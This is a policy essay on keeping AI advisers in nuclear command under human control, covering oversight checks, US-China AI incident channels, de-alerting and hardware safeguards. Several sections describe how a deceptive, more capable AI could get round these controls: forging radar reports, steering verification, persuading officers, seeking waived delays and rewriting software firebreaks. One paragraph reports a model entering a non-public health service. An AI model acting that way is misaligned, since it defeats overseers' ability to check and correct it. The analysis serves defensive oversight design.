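Russia opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it says, international law doesn't define them. It is right about the law, though the objection also suits a government that dislikes outside limits. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, partly because it includes no way to hold anyone accountable.

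### A signature without a judgement

An officer who approves every recommendation an AI makes can satisfy a rule requiring human approval without exercising any judgement. The approval record can't show whether this is happening, because a careful officer would also approve everything if the AI were always right. A military could test for it by planting wrong recommendations in exercises. If an officer missed all 20 planted errors, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that the officer would catch fewer than 14 per cent of such errors in general. This test is cheap and worth running on today's systems. But testers have to know that the planted errors are errors, so with a far more capable AI they could test only for the kinds of mistake that people can recognise.

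A requirement for human control can still let AI errors through, even if its wording covers "informing" decisions. Before the Chinese ship incident, an analyst helped inform commanders, but the chatbot's error still got through. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams asks what human control means once leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or once AI has sped up decisions so much that people need AI to keep up.

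### Which checks would survive a superior adviser?

A military can add other checks besides the person in the loop. Some of these work only if the checkers are about as capable as the AI adviser, so they would fail when the adviser is far more capable, which is when they are most needed.

| Check | What it relies on | With a far more capable adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evidence | Sensors and people the AI cannot influence | Works for observable facts, not for forecasts |
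| Second AI adviser | Comparable skill and separate aims | Fails if the second system is much weaker |
| Enforced delay | A clock the AI cannot change | Helps if good evidence arrives in the meantime |
| Two-person approval | Two people who judge separately | Weak, since the AI may persuade both |
| Rehearsed operation without AI | Trained staff and manual equipment | Works, but decisions are slower and perhaps worse |
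| Fail-safe review | Reviewers who can find the faults | Works for wiring and procedures, not for the AI's aims |

**Independent evidence** holds up well on physical facts, because whether a missile is in the air doesn't depend on how clever the adviser is. It can't settle what the rival's leaders will do next week. The adviser also must not choose where people look. Suppose it has falsified the reports of four radar stations out of ten. If officers telephone three of the ten at random, they have an 83 per cent chance of reaching at least one whose crew will contradict the adviser. If the adviser suggests which three to call, all of them may be stations whose reports it left alone.

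**A second AI adviser** could spot errors that people miss. If each AI has an independent 5 per cent chance of having bad aims, the chance that both do is 0.25 per cent. That chance could be close to 5 per cent if both were trained the same way, because the training could give both the same bad aims. The military also needs a rule for when the two disagree. Acting by default would let one dishonest system start a war, while holding fire would let it block a necessary response. Holding fire is the better default where the forces would survive a mistake.

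**Delay** helps expose false claims only if officers use the time to check them. If they check a false claim once an hour and each check has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it, a 12-hour wait would expose it 93 per cent of the time. A far more capable AI adviser might cut the chance per check to 1 per cent, and the same wait would then expose the claim only 11 per cent of the time. Delay is therefore most useful when combined with evidence that the adviser cannot influence.

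Two-person approval was designed to stop one rogue or mistaken individual. If two officers judged separately and each rejected a bad recommendation 30 per cent of the time, both would approve it 49 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one officer alone. If both read the same persuasive briefing and always reached the same conclusion, they would approve it 70 per cent of the time, as often as one officer would. One remedy is to have the second officer write down a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the United States, the two-person rule covers the crews that carry out a launch order but not the president, who can give the order alone.

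**Practising without AI** may be the most dependable check, because people can switch off an AI system without understanding it. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly out of concern that hackers might disable satellite navigation. A headquarters could similarly turn off its AI adviser for one week each month. Without regular practice, commanders may lose the ability to work without the AI, even if they are still formally allowed to ignore it.

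**Fail-safe reviews** are periodic, independent examinations meant to minimise the risk of nuclear systems being used by accident, by mistake or without authorisation. The former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led one for the United States in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new kind of review that accounts for AI. Williams warns that AI may break three assumptions behind past reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Frontier AI developers also generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

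A review could still find out where AI is already involved in the nuclear system, which would be valuable because governments have only a limited understanding of this. Reviewers can trace a cable from an AI's computer to a communications centre without knowing the AI's goals. But they couldn't certify that a far more capable AI adviser was honest, and a government that took a completed review as proof of honesty might become less careful than before.

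Commanders could also abolish the checks. After ten years of excellent advice, an AI adviser might recommend a shorter delay or fewer manual drills, with good figures on the time saved. A delay that commanders can waive on the AI's advice gives no protection against that AI. Waiving it should therefore require approval, given in peacetime, from someone outside the headquarters, such as a legislative committee.

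### What did Washington and Beijing agree?

Even if a country has careful rules for its own forces, a rival could mistake an incident caused by an AI for an attack. Shortly before the September summit, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other was responsible, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists their proposals, which include putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over major cyberattacks, and opening a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

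In New York that month, the two governments had held a dialogue on AI within their trade talks for the first time, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the two sides. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

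The American version calls the forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had adopted the term, which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The name therefore doesn't mean that the two countries have an agreement about superior systems.

Bessent expected the November round to cover shared testing methods and a direct way to alert the other side to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails were good, but BigGo Finance's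 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had not defined the minimum.

The same day, Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

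The leaders' meeting thus produced general support for guardrails but no published terms for the channel. It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue. Five days after the leaders met, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the talks should cover next, still listed the round as scheduled for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

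### Who answers the message, and what happens then?

Public statements before the November summit did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

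Economic officials have led the talks. They may be the right people to discuss a company's faulty model, but if that model entered a nuclear command network, someone with military authority would have to answer a call within minutes. Even a direct line doesn't guarantee an answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

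Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses an often-suggested model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. They are open around the clock and mostly pass routine notices required by treaties. This routine work is useful because staff on both sides learn that the equipment works and what a normal message looks like. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

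Deciding what should trigger a message is harder. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. Should Washington tell Beijing about such an incident? Reporting only serious incidents would spare both governments embarrassment, but the first message might then arrive in the middle of an emergency. If they also reported minor ones, they would get used to exchanging messages but reveal more about their countries' laboratories.

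The Chinese commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published on Wallstreetcn, proposes that China and the United States start by grading risks together. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that doesn't report one. A low threshold for brief notices and a higher one for technical details seems a reasonable compromise.

How a government responds to an alert depends on what the alert contains. Suppose China finds an American AI in its command network and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington sent it. A bare denial changes nothing, because a guilty government would deny it just as readily. Now suppose an innocent government would hand over logs that let China find and remove the AI 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one only 10 per cent of the time. If China receives the logs, the chance that Washington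 sent the AI falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 11 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the two governments should agree in advance on the technical evidence an alert would include.

### How would older agreements cope?

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It used a pair of teleprinter links rather than a telephone, because written messages give leaders time to think and leave less room for mistranslation. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying there only to investigate. Soviet naval officers nearby might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

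In 1971 the two countries added an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to warn the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. They also promised notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if someone appeared to be interfering with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The provision on interference fits the AI problem well, but China isn't a party to the agreement. Compliance has been mixed. In November 1979 Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the false alarm at NORAD, which Moscow seems to have learned about from the press.

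The table compares these arrangements with newer proposals in the three cases.

| Measure | AI advises a military | AI serves a rival | AI acts for itself | How to check compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline or incident channel | Leaders can compare the AI's account with the rival's | The rival can explain a strange event | Governments can tell each other that neither ordered an attack | Frequent test messages |
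| Accident agreement | Brings in facts from outside the AI's briefing | Obliges the rival to report interference and accidents | Spreads warnings, if the victim notices the intrusion | Mostly afterwards, from sensors and leaks |
| De-alerting | Bad advice cannot lead to a launch in minutes | Makes accidental war less likely but may tempt a strike | Faked warnings cannot cause a quick launch | Inspections and seals for silos, but submarines are harder |
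| Pledge not to interfere with nuclear command | Limits what commanders may ask the AI to do | Reduces one fear, if the rival is believable | Does not bind the AI | Nearly impossible until someone finds an intruder |
| Hardware guarantees | Can keep the AI's output away from launch circuits | Can show how the rival uses known chips | Can limit its computing power until it finds a way around | Chip records and physical inspection |

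None of these channels reaches the AI. If it acts on its own behalf, they are mainly useful for keeping two frightened governments from blaming each other.

### De-alerting and the race to rearm

Kimball urges nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and de-alerting would enforce that by physically preventing a quick launch. It would protect against a superior AI adviser or a forged radar picture, because even a president who was convinced by either couldn't fire missiles whose warheads were in storage. The usual objection is that a state could secretly restore its weapons first and attack before its opponent was ready.

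That temptation grows with the time inspectors take to notice cheating. Suppose each side keeps 400 de-alerted missiles in silos, and a cheating state can restore ten an hour, each with three warheads. If inspectors raise the alarm after three hours, the cheater has 90 warheads ready, too few to hit even a quarter of the other side's silos. If they take 30 hours, it has 900, enough to aim two at every silo. Verification therefore matters more to the stability of de-alerting than how long a missile takes to restore.

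A superior system might forge the signals from electronic seals, turning three hours into thirty. Inspectors who live near the silos and report home with their own radios would be harder to deceive. Missile submarines at sea would remove much of the temptation to attack the silos, since destroying every silo would not prevent retaliation. A state could take its silo missiles off alert at fairly low risk if it believes its submarines are safe. It will resist doing so if it fears its rival's AI has found them, even though leaving the silos on alert exposes it to faked warnings.

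Agreements without verification achieve less. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could tell whether the other had done so.

### Keeping AI away from nuclear command

A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command systems would cover the networks whose failure is most likely to cause panic. It has some precedent in the last American-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to monitor compliance. That treaty expired in February 2026.

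Governments would struggle to verify such a pledge for computer networks. Spying on a network requires much the same access as disabling it, so a government that finds an intruder can't tell which was intended. Some American warning satellites also track conventional missiles, which gives an enemy a reason to blind them in a conventional war. And if the two sides exchanged lists of protected systems, each would learn which of the other's systems to target.

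India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. Kimball reports that India struck infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, though these sites may not have been on the lists. A similar pledge covering command networks would probably not hold through a major war, but it could still be useful in peacetime. It would give commanders a clear reason to keep their AI agents out of a rival's networks, and a government that found an intruder could demand an explanation.

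Kimball also proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that block AI actions leading towards nuclear use. A far more capable AI might rewrite a firebreak made of software, but it can't send a signal back along an optical cable that has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Engineers already use such one-way links, called data diodes. With one in place, an AI adviser could receive radar data but not send commands back to the radar. Its advice would still reach commanders on a screen, so a diode wouldn't stop it from persuading them.

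A secure part of an AI chip could also provide evidence to a rival by keeping a signed record of the programs the chip had run. Inspectors could compare the records from a random sample of chips with what the owner had declared. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips were doing forbidden work, a sample of 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance.

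Hardware guarantees could help governments verify a limit on large training runs, which need buildings full of chips. They are much less useful for checking whether an AI advises a nuclear headquarters, since a finished model may run on a few machines in a bunker closed to foreign inspectors. They would also miss undeclared chips. A superior system might find a flaw in the chips or persuade someone to swap them, so the guarantees look most valuable before such a system exists.

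### When the channel carries a lie

A trusted channel can mislead more people than having no channel would. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, carried private messages between Khrushchev and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. Bolshakov passed on assurances that Moscow was sending Cuba only defensive weapons, while Soviet crews were preparing nuclear missiles there. He apparently didn't know about the missiles, so his honesty didn't protect the Americans from being misled.

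A far more capable AI could use a channel in the same way. If it served a rival, it could write reassuring messages while preparing an attack, tailoring each one to what the reader wanted to believe. If it acted for itself, it might forge messages in both directions. An AI adviser wouldn't have to tamper with the channel if it could persuade its own government to send a false message.

The 1963 hotline offers a partial defence. Each side encrypted its messages with tapes of random characters that it had delivered in advance through its embassy, and no eavesdropper without the tapes could break the code, however capable. Similar methods could authenticate messages today. They would show which office had sent a message, but not whether the message was true or whether an AI had persuaded the sender to write it.

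Having officers from rival countries monitor warning data together could add another check. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado and watched American missile-warning data, in case the year-2000 computer bug caused a false alarm. The two countries agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow but never did. An AI that controlled the shared data could still have fooled everyone in the room. Deceiving them would have been harder if each officer could also telephone a radar site at home and ask the crew what they saw.
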